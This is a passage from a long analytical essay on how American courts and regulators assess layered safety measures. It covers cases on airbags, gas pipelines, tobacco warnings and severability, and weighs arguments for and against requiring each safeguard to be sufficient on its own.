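The agency still has to give good reasons for the step it takes. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned two safeguards against one harm. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to protect people in front seats automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Officials expected this to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The carmakers then planned to fit automatic belts in nearly every car, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement, saying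 it could no longer be sure the benefit would justify the cost of about $1 billion.

All nine justices held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Doubts about whether one of the two permitted devices would work did not justify dropping the requirement for the other. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays on unless the driver detaches it, so drivers who don't bother to fasten an ordinary belt would be more likely to wear one.

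Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to accept. A rule that solves only a tenth of the problem can avoid all four faults. The ruling also gives imperfect safeguards some protection, because an agency that wants to remove one has to consider fixing the defect instead. But the Court said that serious uncertainty about a safeguard could justify revoking it if the agency explained itself properly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission met that standard when it dropped the separate limits for the barriers at Yucca Mountain.

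### Five standards for gas pipelines

Congress can demand more than this from an agency. Before the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) issues a safety standard, it must make a "reasoned determination" that the standard's benefits justify its costs. In August 2022 PHMSA issued a rule containing many new standards for gas pipelines. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, which represents pipeline companies, generally supported the rule but challenged five of the standards. The D.C. Circuit reviewed each of the five separately in *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA* (2024).

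| Subject | What operators had to do | PHMSA's account of the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welded seams | Immediately repair certain thinning along seams, including those welded with high-frequency current | None, because an industry code already required the repairs | Struck down for high-frequency seams, which the code did not cover |
| Cracks | Immediately repair any crack likely to fail below 1.25 times the maximum permitted pressure | No calculation | Struck down |
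| Dents | Re-examine an unrepaired dent within a fifth of the time it would take to cause a failure | No discussion | Struck down |
| Corrosion | Run a programme to monitor and limit corrosion by the gas | First none, then hard to determine | Struck down |
| Cracking from stress and corrosion | Dig at least three inspection holes in each segment | Negligible | Upheld |

The D.C. Circuit did not strike down any of the four standards on the ground that it would fail to prevent accidents by itself, and it did not dispute that they would help. The old threshold for repairing cracks was 1.1 times the permitted pressure, so an operator could leave a pipe that was likely to burst at 1.15 times. PHMSA considered that margin inadequate, and the court did not say PHMSA was wrong. It said that PHMSA could not weigh a benefit against a cost it had never worked out.

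PHMSA also argued that it could assess the combined effects of "similar, mutually reinforcing" provisions. That argument suits a layered regime, but the D.C. Circuit did not decide it because PHMSA had not calculated the cost of the new crack threshold, either separately or combined with other provisions. When the question comes up again, judges will decide for themselves under *Loper Bright* whether "the intended standard" is one provision or the package.

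The standard that survived has the weakest stated benefit. PHMSA said it did not expect the inspection holes, on their own, to measurably change the risk of leaks or accidents, and pointed instead to the value of making its expectations clear. The ruling does not establish that a standard with no measurable effect is good enough, because the association had complained only that a late change of wording, from one kind of "segment" to another, could triple the digging. PHMSA said the two terms meant the same thing, and the judges accepted that. They refused to consider any broader challenge because the association had not raised one with PHMSA first.

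### Paying its own way

Most agencies work under a similar instruction from the White House, *Circular A-4*, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules. OMB issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, until OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. President Trump had ordered the change on 31 January 2025 in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*.

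Under the 2003 edition, agencies should analyse the distinct provisions of a rule separately. Where one provision affects the value of another, they should compare the net benefits of the whole rule with and without each provision. This is the contribution test measured in net benefits, which is very different from asking whether a provision would achieve the aim alone.

Suppose leaks from a network of pipes cause $100 million of damage a year. A regulator is considering requiring companies to inspect their pipes, repair known defects, and file a weekly report.

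| Requirements in force | Cost | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Repair only | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Inspection and repair | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Inspection, repair and report | 38 | 61 | 23 |

Inspection and repair would each cost more than its benefits if required alone. With the other in place, though, inspection adds $45 million of benefit for $10 million, and repair adds $60 million for $20 million. (As with Brazil's two tyre bans, the contributions add up to more than the total.) The weekly report adds only $1 million for $8 million, but the benefits of the package that includes it still far exceed the costs. A rule that made companies replace every pipe might achieve the aim alone by preventing all $100 million of damage, yet fail because it cost $500 million.

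Nuclear companies complained that the NRC was hiding requirements like the weekly report inside larger packages. In the Federal Register (2004), the NRC agreed that "bundling" could mask a requirement that was not worth its cost. It decided that a requirement belongs in a package if it is necessary to the purpose of the rule or increases the net benefit. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to require both conditions. The NRC replied that this would exclude every worthwhile improvement that was not strictly necessary.

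A group of reactor owners asked the NRC to analyze requirements separately by default and to justify any exception. The NRC refused to go that far. It said that when several requirements are all necessary, the decision-maker can only adopt the whole initiative or drop it, so separate analyses "cannot contribute to this decision". For example, knowing that the inspection and repair rules in the table would each lose money alone does not help someone who would never adopt one without the other.

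The weakness of the NRC's rule is that the agency decides what is necessary. If a regulator describes its purpose as "inspection, repair and reporting", the weekly report becomes necessary by definition. The NRC relied on peer review, management oversight and public comment to prevent this. That may be enough for an industry as well organised as nuclear power, but critics of other agencies have less time and money.

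Agencies also have a growing reason to bundle provisions into a single rule. Nou and Stiglitz found in the *Yale Law Journal* that the practice had been increasing for two decades. They pointed out that President Trump's first-term order to repeal two regulations for each new one rewards agencies for putting more into every new rule. Executive Order 14192 strengthened that incentive by raising the number to ten, even though it also restored the instruction to analyse provisions separately.

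### Rules that restrict speech

Courts scrutinize a measure much more closely if it restricts speech, because the First Amendment protects speech. For commercial speech such as advertising, they use a test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). If the speech is truthful and concerns something legal, the government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. In 1993 the Supreme Court explained that a restriction directly advances the interest if it reduces the harm "to a material degree". The government must show this with evidence, not speculation.

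In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Court applied the test to several layers of one policy. The Attorney General of Massachusetts had issued regulations to keep children away from tobacco. They banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, banned indoor advertising lower than five feet from the floor in shops in the same area, and required shops to keep tobacco where customers couldn't reach it without asking a salesperson. The Court held that federal law barred the state from regulating cigarette advertising in this way, so it considered the advertising rules only for cigars and smokeless tobacco.

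The outdoor ban directly advanced the state's aim, but it went too far because it would have covered around 90% of the land in the largest cities. The height rule did not even advance the aim. The Court observed that not all children are under five feet tall, and that those who are can look up. The appeals court had upheld the height rule because it placed so little burden on speech, but the Supreme Court said that a small burden does not excuse a restriction that lacks adequate justification.

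The rule on keeping tobacco out of reach survived, although it could not stop teenagers from smoking by itself. The Court reviewed it less strictly because it regulated how shops sell their goods rather than speech. The height rule failed because it contributed too little, and the Court demanded proof of a contribution only because the rule affected speech. The Court relied on common sense, since nobody had measured where children look in shops. An advertisement beside the sweets may tempt a six-year-old more than one near the ceiling, and the Court conceded that the state might want to target displays like that, but it thought a height limit on every advertisement was a poor way to do so.

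### Graphic warnings on cigarette packs

The hardest version of the test came in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2012). Congress had ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add colour pictures to the warnings on cigarette packs, covering the top half of the front and back. The FDA chose nine, including one of a man smoking through a hole in his throat. Tobacco companies objected to having to carry the government's message on their packs, and the D.C. Circuit struck the pictures down by two votes to one.

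The majority understood the aim as reducing the number of smokers. The FDA estimated that the pictures would lower the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, and admitted that this was in general statistically indistinguishable from zero. Evidence from Canada, which had used such warnings since 2000, did not help the FDA's case, because Canada had raised tobacco taxes and restricted smoking in public during the same period. Surveys in other countries found that such pictures made smokers think about quitting, but the majority called it speculation to assume that they would then quit.

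An effect of 0.088 percentage points is about 200,000 smokers, which is a large effect for a measure that costs only some printing. It is also too small for any ordinary survey to detect, which hurt the government here because, unlike Australia in the plain-packaging dispute, it had the burden of proof. Requiring a regulator to prove one measure's separate effect on the final outcome comes close to forbidding that measure whenever the government is using several sensible measures at once.

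In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit, in a case about labels showing where meat came from, overruled the part of the decision that had kept the FDA from using a test that is easier for the government to meet. That test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets the government require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome. AI developers have since begun to bring similar challenges to laws that require them to publish information.

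The FDA meanwhile changed its stated aim. When it issued eleven new picture warnings in 2020, it said they were meant to improve public understanding of the risks of smoking, which it could test directly by showing people the warnings and asking what they had learned. In March 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the new warnings against the First Amendment challenge, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In January 2025 a judge in Texas blocked them, ruling that Congress had specified nine warnings, not eleven.

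The two rounds of litigation are good evidence that the aim a regulator chooses for a safeguard can matter more than the safeguard's strength. A picture that cannot be shown to reduce smoking may easily be shown to inform smokers. But a regulator who defends the picture as a way to inform smokers can no longer claim that the courts have accepted it as a way to reduce smoking.

### Laws that leave part of the problem alone

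A challenger can also argue that a restriction on speech is *underinclusive*, meaning that it leaves alone other things that cause the same harm. This may suggest that the government is using the harm as an excuse to silence somebody. It may also mean that the law exempts so much that it achieves nothing. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), for example, the government defended a ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels as a way to stop brewers from competing on strength. But brewers in much of the country could print the same figure in their advertisements, so the Supreme Court found that the ban could not directly advance that aim.

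But an underinclusive law can survive even *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding standard, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge, had signed a letter asking for campaign donations. Florida banned judicial candidates from asking for money themselves, but let their campaign committees ask and let candidates write thank-you notes to donors. Williams-Yulee argued that a donor could gain just as much influence by giving through a committee, so the ban did nothing for public confidence in judges.

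Five of the nine justices upheld the ban. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that underinclusiveness can raise "a red flag", but that the First Amendment has no separate rule against it. He wrote that a state may focus on what worries it most without dealing with every aspect of a problem at once. He thought the ban did that, because a personal request from a judge puts more pressure on a lawyer than a request from a committee. This is plausible, but he relied largely on intuition, much as the Court had when it rejected the height rule in *Lorillard*. Courts that require proof that a measure contributes to its goal don't always require the same kind of proof.

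The Court repeated the principle in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had banned American companies from distributing or hosting the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The company objected that the law singled out TikTok, although other Chinese apps, including shopping apps, also collect Americans' data. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law may burden speech if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. They upheld the law unanimously. Congress had good reason to begin with TikTok because the app had about 170 million American users.

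Intermediate scrutiny is worded almost as a pure contribution test, since the government must show that it would achieve its interest "less effectively" without the law. TikTok had offered alternatives, such as disclosure rules and an agreement with the government on data security, but the Court did not require Congress to prefer them. The Court could uphold the law without settling any disagreement about how much the sale would protect Americans' data while other apps kept collecting it.

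### When a court removes one layer

In all of these cases the judges assessed a measure with the other measures in place. When judges strike a measure down, they must instead consider whether the rest of the law or regulation can remain in force without it, a question known as *severability*.

When a court strikes down part of a statute, it usually applies the test from *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). The rest of the statute stands if it can still operate as a law, unless it is evident that the legislature would not have enacted it alone. When part of a regulation is invalid, the D.C. Circuit asks whether there is "substantial doubt" that the agency would have adopted the rest alone. It readily keeps provisions that operate independently of one another. In the Yucca Mountain case, for instance, it struck down the 10,000-year limit and left the rest of the licensing rule in place.

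In the pipeline case, the provisions were not independent. Operators normally have to repair serious dents within fixed times, but they could avoid or delay a repair if an engineering analysis showed that the pipe was not at risk. They then had to reinspect the dent before it could become dangerous. An operator who expected a dent to cause a failure in ten years had to divide that time by a safety factor of five and reinspect within two years. The association had proposed a factor of two, which would have allowed five years.

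After the D.C. Circuit found that PHMSA had never considered the cost of the factor of five, the association asked the judges to strike only that provision and keep the rest of the procedure for analysing dents. PHMSA replied that the whole procedure should go. The judges agreed with PHMSA and struck all of it, because otherwise operators could use the exception without the condition that made it safe. Backstop deadlines of seven or ten years would still have applied, but those might have come much too late.

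Severability depends on whether the other safeguards still work, not on whether they are enough. The judges did not ask whether the remaining pipeline rules would prevent accidents without the dent procedure. In the hotel described earlier, suppose a court cancelled the rule requiring smoke alarms. The sprinklers would still work, so the rule requiring them would probably survive, even though more guests would die. But if magnets held the fire doors open until the alarm sounded, the doors would stay open during a fire, and a court might well strike down the rule that permits the magnets. The best predictor of whether a layer will survive is therefore whether it can work without the cancelled one.

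Whether each safeguard can operate without the others matters more in practice when a company challenges a layered regime than anywhere else in American law. The company can get every safeguard struck down by defeating one and persuading the court that the others depend on it, so it rarely has to prove that each is useless. In defending the first safeguard, the government will have stressed how well they all work together, and it then has to argue that the others can work without it.

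The government sometimes argues that one measure cannot work without another. The Obama administration defended the 2010 Affordable Care Act's requirement that people buy health insurance. But it also said that if the requirement fell, the rules making insurers accept sick customers at ordinary prices should fall too, because healthy people would drop out and premiums would soar. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 2012 and did not reach that question. Congress later reduced the penalty for going uninsured to zero from 2019 but kept the rules for insurers. The market did not collapse, probably because subsidies protected most buyers from higher premiums. A court that had accepted the administration's prediction would have struck down rules that turned out to work without an enforced requirement.

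Agencies often add a *severability clause* to a rule, which says that the rest of the rule should survive if a court strikes any part. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) made such clauses much less reliable. The EPA had set limits on smog-forming pollution for 23 states, choosing controls that were cost-effective across the group. Lawsuits then suspended the plan in 12 of them. The EPA had been warned that this might happen and had added a severability clause, but the Supreme Court put the plan on hold by five votes to four. The majority said that, even with the clause, the EPA had not explained why the same controls still made sense for fewer states. This reasoning applies *State Farm* to severability. On that reasoning, a regulator who adopts several safeguards should explain, when writing the rule, which of them it would keep without the others and why.

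## The arguments for and against testing each safeguard alone

Most of the courts and agencies described so far have not required each safeguard to be sufficient on its own, but they were applying particular statutes and treaties. Someone designing a new regime can still ask whether testing each safeguard separately would make people safer. Four main arguments favour separate tests and four oppose them. Most of these arguments count for or against only some of the possible tests, and the strictest test, standalone sufficiency, has the least support.

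### A reliable whole from unreliable parts

The theory of deliberate redundancy came from computing. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, John von Neumann worked out in 1956 how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. If three machines are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

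The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea of redundancy to government in 1969. He opened his article by describing an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a damaged rudder. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this made it reliable. Administrative reformers, by contrast, saw overlap between government offices as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about Landau's theory, illustrates the risk of having no overlap with a process of 100 steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

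Landau argued that a few redundant parts can make a system much safer, because the chance of failure falls geometrically as parts are added. A backup that fails one time in ten cuts the chance of system failure to a tenth, and a second such backup cuts it to a hundredth. Overlap can also expose mistakes. Acquisition Talk says the US Department of Defense paid an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch, and learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only when SpaceX built a competing rocket.

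Landau's theory is the best general case against requiring each safeguard to be sufficient on its own, because the whole can meet a target that none of its parts could meet. But the theory also supports requiring each part to perform at some minimum level and to fail independently of the others. If each of von Neumann's three machines is wrong 60% of the time, their majority vote is wrong more often, about 65% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one machine.

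Much overlap in government, however, is unplanned. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found more than a hundred American federal programmes for surface transport and eighty-two for teacher quality. He blamed congressional committees, whose responsibilities overlap and whose members like to have their own programmes. Other legal scholars had defended such overlap on Landau's grounds, arguing, for example, that food stamps and a tax credit for low-paid workers both relieve poverty and would probably fail independently. That is plausible if one agency mismanages its programme, but a Congress determined to cut welfare could shrink both in one bill.

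### The combined effect is too uncertain

1. A regulator who judges safeguards only as a set must estimate how often they all fail together.
2. That depends on how many causes of failure they share, which nobody can measure well.
3. The regulator can avoid the estimate by making each safeguard sufficient alone. *Objection:* one sufficient safeguard is enough, because a set normally fails no more often than its strongest member.
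4. Therefore, regulators should require each safeguard to be sufficient alone.

Aviation provides good evidence that shared causes of failure are hard to foresee. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which the crew restarted after descending below the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought this failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software produced a number too big for them to handle, and the rocket broke up.

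Engineers can test two parts together, but in a very reliable system both fail at once too rarely for laboratory tests to measure the rate. Experiments suggest that building the parts differently helps, though less than complete independence would. Downer points out that different designs may still share assumptions about what is normal. If two teams each design an engine to survive birds of up to four pounds, a twenty-pound swan could disable both engines.

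This evidence does not justify requiring each layer to be adequate on its own, because one very strong layer is enough to meet the target at the solvent tank. The other two would then protect the river if someone had overestimated the strong one.

The argument does support independence. A regulator worried about shared causes of failure should ask what the safeguards have in common, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a piece of software. fs.blog quotes an American aircraft rule that had designers consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems" and required any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, whichever part caused it. When regulators are unsure how safeguards work in combination, this approach is better than testing each part alone because it makes somebody look for the connections between them.

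### The keepers of each layer relax

Roger Johnston tested security systems for weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Johnston (2010), in *Layered Security*, a version of his article "Lessons for Layering", described a scene he had watched at least two dozen times, including at nuclear facilities. Somebody shows a security manager an easy way to defeat one device, along with a cheap remedy. The manager replies that the site has other layers and does nothing. The argument runs as follows:

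1. The people who look after one safeguard know that others exist.
2. Because they know this, they take less care. *Objection:* nobody has measured how much less, and if the loss is small, extra safeguards still help.
3. If the keepers of every safeguard take less care, the set is weaker than the figures for its parts suggest.
4. Therefore, regulators should test each safeguard as if nothing else stood behind it.

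The best-known version of this argument concerns guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to add more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. One of the new guards might be working for the terrorists, which would be a common-cause failure. Guards might do less because they expected their colleagues to act (*social shirking*). And people might take more risks because they felt safer (*overcompensation*).

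*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers made each one less careful, but a single crash cannot show that a smaller team would have found the mistake.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) showed that the result depends heavily on how much each extra guard reduces the effectiveness of the others. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

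| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, but under the others, six guards are much better than one. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because people with experience guarding such sites hire large forces, but he said no public data could settle the matter. Adding guards might even make each one more reliable. Guards at some American plants told interviewers they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay.

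Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three effects on a computer. In the model, infiltrators could make a growing guard force less secure, especially if managers could not supervise the new recruits. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging, while overcompensation did not make the system backfire. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so the result does not answer Bunn.

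In two laboratory experiments reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), volunteers searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither made less effort than people working alone. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Pairs found more targets than single inspectors in both experiments.

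Other experiments that Cymek reviews had worse results. In one, people cross-checked the decisions of an automated chemical plant. People in pairs each checked so much less that a pair together checked about as much as one person alone. Shirking can therefore remove almost none of the benefit of a second person, or all of it.

Requiring each safeguard to be sufficient alone would probably not stop the people who run it from relying on the others. In a document-checking experiment, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had checked first, but not when the first checker was less reliable. If every safeguard were sufficient alone, the people running each one would have even more reason to rely on the rest.

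The argument supports requiring minimum performance, as long as inspectors measure the safeguard in daily use and not only when it is new. Johnston wanted each layer "taken seriously in its own right" and improved as far as practical, while managers monitored how the layers worked together, which is much less strict than requiring each layer to be adequate on its own.

### Nobody answers for a total

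1. An inspector can compare one safeguard with a fixed level and order its keeper to repair it.
2. If the law limits only the total risk, a weak part may break no rule, and nobody has to answer for it. *Objection:* a regulator can hold the operator to whatever level its own calculation assumes for each part.
3. People look after a safeguard better when they must answer for it.
4. Therefore, the law should impose a separate duty for each safeguard.

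Johnston blamed layered security for a loss of personal accountability. A guard or an office worker who notices a stranger behaving oddly may not challenge him, assuming that somebody else will. Cymek's results also suggest that accountability matters. When first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks, they searched at least as hard as people working alone. Cymek suggests making individuals accountable as one remedy for shirking.

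The argument for testing each safeguard alone is strongest when different organisations run different layers. More than a dozen American federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, according to Doran. With a national limit on food poisoning, the public could see whether the agencies had succeeded together, but not which of them had failed.

When one company runs every layer, the objection is very strong. Under the drinking-water rules, filtration counts toward the required total only while the operator complies with the filter standards, so a required total produces duties that an inspector can enforce. The regulator of the solvent tank could likewise write the alarm's assumed failure rate into the company's licence. The remaining difference is that the company would choose that rate, which matters if it later discovers that the alarm is poor and offsets this with a more optimistic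 estimate for the valve. Nevada feared this kind of offsetting at Yucca Mountain.

Separate duties also do not keep safeguards independent. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that suffered failures in several engines after the same maintenance staff left the sealing rings out of the oil lines on all three. A separate duty for each engine would not have helped if the same people had carried out all three in the same way.

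So this argument supports a minimum performance requirement and nothing stricter. It also doesn't help determine how high the minimum should be, since an inspector can enforce a rule for five-minute fire doors as easily as one for thirty-minute doors.

### The other layers may disappear

Structuralists, the nuclear engineers who put their trust in successive barriers, ask of each barrier what would happen if it failed. Lawmakers can ask the same thing about repeal:

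1. Over the years a regime will lose safeguards, because legislatures repeal them, courts strike them down and staff switch them off.
2. Nobody can predict which safeguards will remain.
3. Whatever remains must achieve the aim. *Objection:* several safeguards usually remain, so they can still achieve it together.
4. Therefore, each safeguard must be sufficient alone.

Safeguards do disappear. Norman added a fourth problem to Sagan's three, called the problem of the dedicated worker. If a locked door gets in the way of urgent work, the most committed employees will prop it open with a waste basket. A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. In 1995, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its second valve slide was rarely used. If that slide had failed unnoticed, the aircraft could have flown for a long time one fault away from disaster.

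Politicians also remove backups. Congress had authorised two manufacturers to make engines for the F-35 fighter so that one could replace the other, but in 2011 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for the second engine, largely because of its cost, as Doran notes. A backup is an obvious target for budget cuts because it isn't needed until something else fails.

None of this requires each safeguard to be sufficient alone. Suppose a regime needs its safeguards to fail together no more than one time in 1,000, and each fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons. Three safeguards meet the target, and five would still meet it after losing any two. Landau's remedy is to add spare safeguards in this way, and adding two may well cost less than making every safeguard reliable enough to fail only one time in 1,000.

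The remedy works only if the losses are also unrelated. One election could remove three of five safeguards, and one impatient manager could switch off several at once. Regulators can reduce this danger by putting different people in charge of different safeguards. They should also make sure that each safeguard can operate without the others, since a court that cancels one may otherwise cancel those that depend on it.

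The argument therefore supports independence and the stronger reading of the no-sole-reliance rule, which requires the remaining safeguards to be enough after any one fails. It supports requiring each safeguard to be sufficient alone only in a regime that has two layers or is expected to lose all but one. Even then, that requirement might hasten the losses it guards against, because an official finding that each of the other safeguards is enough on its own would give a strong argument to a legislator who wants to repeal one.

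### Useful partial measures would fail the test

1. A safeguard that cannot achieve the aim alone fails the test of standalone sufficiency. *Objection:* the test might push companies to develop something stronger.
2. Many regimes consist entirely of such safeguards, although together they achieve the aim.
3. A court or regulator applying the test would have to reject all of them.
4. Therefore, the test could leave people with no protection where they had enough.

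Brazil relied on this reasoning when it defended its two import bans on tyres, and plant-health officials accept it whenever they admit fruit under a systems approach. Johnston, who distrusts layering in general, accepts it for medicine packaging. A bottle may have a sealed box, a plastic film round the cap and a foil seal underneath. Since a tamperer can easily defeat each of them, he concedes that combining them may be all manufacturers can do for now.

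Johnston also observes that very little research goes into better seals, which gives the objection some weight. If regulators refused to accept three poor seals, manufacturers might invest in a good one. But customers would have less protection while they waited, and manufacturers might never develop the good seal. A regulator who wants stronger seals could keep the three layers and raise the minimum standard for each over several years.

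For some harms, no improvement to a safeguard would make it adequate on its own. Johnston points out that a fence and a tamper-evident seal are not backups for each other, because the fence keeps out strangers while the seal detects theft by staff. Suppose a warehouse would suffer 100 thefts a year without either safeguard, 60 by outsiders and 40 by staff, and its owner wants to cut them by 80%. A fence that stops 90% of thefts by outsiders leaves 46 thefts, and seals that prevent 90% of thefts by staff leave 64. Together they leave ten, which meets the target. Even a perfect fence would leave 40, so no fence could meet the target alone.

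The argument supports judging each safeguard by what it contributes. It is compatible with minimum performance standards, because the owner can still insist on a good fence and good seals. But it supports only safeguards that help, and some do harm. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft on a flight is 10% with one engine and 2.8% with two, but it rises to 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four because each extra engine can also explode.

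Boeing has argued on similar grounds that its 777 is safer with two engines. In Downer's example, any one of the four engines can keep the aircraft flying alone, so an inspector who tested only for that would approve all four. An inspector applying the contribution test would reject the third and fourth.

### The money buys too little safety

1. A company has a limited amount to spend on safety.
2. A separate standard makes it spend on every safeguard, including those where money does least good.
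3. Left to choose, the company would spend where the money does most good. *Objection:* with many layers, managers find it hard to tell where that is.
4. Therefore, separate standards buy less safety for the same money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave this as a reason for dropping its separate limits at Yucca Mountain. Economists make a related complaint about overlapping government programmes. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to replace American poverty programmes with a single cash payment.

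The amount of money a separate standard wastes depends on how strict it is. Suppose that at the solvent tank each tenfold improvement in a layer costs $1 million, so a layer that fails one time in ten costs $1 million and one that fails one time in 1,000 costs $3 million. Three ordinary layers cost $3 million and meet the target of one failure in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated. One very strong layer and two ordinary ones cost $5 million and meet the target even if they share every cause of failure. Making all three sufficient alone costs $9 million. The extra $4 million protects against a mistake about the strong layer, but the two ordinary layers already provide some of that protection.

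However, freedom to choose can also waste money. Johnston warns that managers who spread a budget over many layers may leave every one of them too weak to work. If a patrol needs $100,000 a year to cover the night shift, a manager who gives it $50,000 and spends the other $50,000 on half a camera system may get almost nothing from either. Johnston adds that some managers can get funds for a new layer but not for improving an old one, and that they may do well to accept the money in the hope of using it better later.

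This is a good argument against requiring each safeguard to be sufficient alone, but a much weaker one against modest minimums. A minimum set at the level where a safeguard starts to work would prevent the waste that Johnston describes. The argument best supports a total-system standard, provided that the company can estimate the effect of each dollar it spends. Such estimates are uncertain for the reasons already given.

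### One layer is as uncertain as the whole

1. To show that a safeguard is sufficient alone, somebody has to show that it almost never fails.
2. No practical number of tests can show that. *Objection:* tests can show a modest level, such as one failure in ten.
3. Regulators would therefore have to rely on models and judgment, as they do for the whole set.
4. Therefore, testing safeguards alone does not remove the uncertainty about their combined effect.

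Downer explains how aviation regulators deal with very high reliability targets. The FAA requires that a safety-critical element fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers cannot run one machine for that long, but they can show that each of two elements fails no more than one time in 10,000, and multiply to get one in 100 million. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, while showing one in 100 million directly would take about 300 million. Regulators often accept several safeguards because they cannot prove that one is enough.

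Redundancy doesn't remove this difficulty entirely. An aircraft with a spare computer needs a device to detect when the first has failed and switch to the second. If that device had a spare, the aircraft would need another to choose between them, and so on. Engineers have to stop somewhere, so they rely on a single device and try to keep it simple. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched upwards after leaving Perth because a faulty sensor gave a high voltage. The designers had provided a backup, but they had assumed that a broken sensor would give no voltage.

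Given this objection, the argument holds only at demanding levels of reliability. As at the chemical plant, a manageable number of successful tests can show that a safeguard fails no more than one time in ten, or even one in 100. At those levels, the estimate for a single layer is less uncertain than the estimate for the whole system. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27, and shared failures could make the error larger still. Regulators can therefore check that each safeguard meets a modest minimum, but a claim that each one is sufficient for a very strict target often rests on little more than a model.

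In some fields, the whole system is easier to test than its parts. American nuclear sites already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in with weapons like those in laser tag, and Bunn recommends learning from them. These exercises test fences, alarms, guards and communications together. Their main weakness is that the defenders know when one is happening, so the exercises probably don't reveal the shirking that worried Sagan.

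Bunn also points out that a guard force's effectiveness depends on the attack. One that easily defeats three attackers may lose to ten. Regulators therefore define the attack that a site must be able to defeat, and judge the site's defences as a whole against it. Testing each safeguard alone would require the same definition, and for many safeguards such a test would make no sense. An alarm, for example, cannot defeat attackers by itself.

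### Opponents can attack one piece at a time

1. The opponents of a regime choose which safeguard to attack. *Objection:* such attacks also expose useless requirements that a regulator has hidden in a package.
2. Under standalone sufficiency, they win by showing that the safeguard would not achieve the aim alone, which is true of most safeguards.
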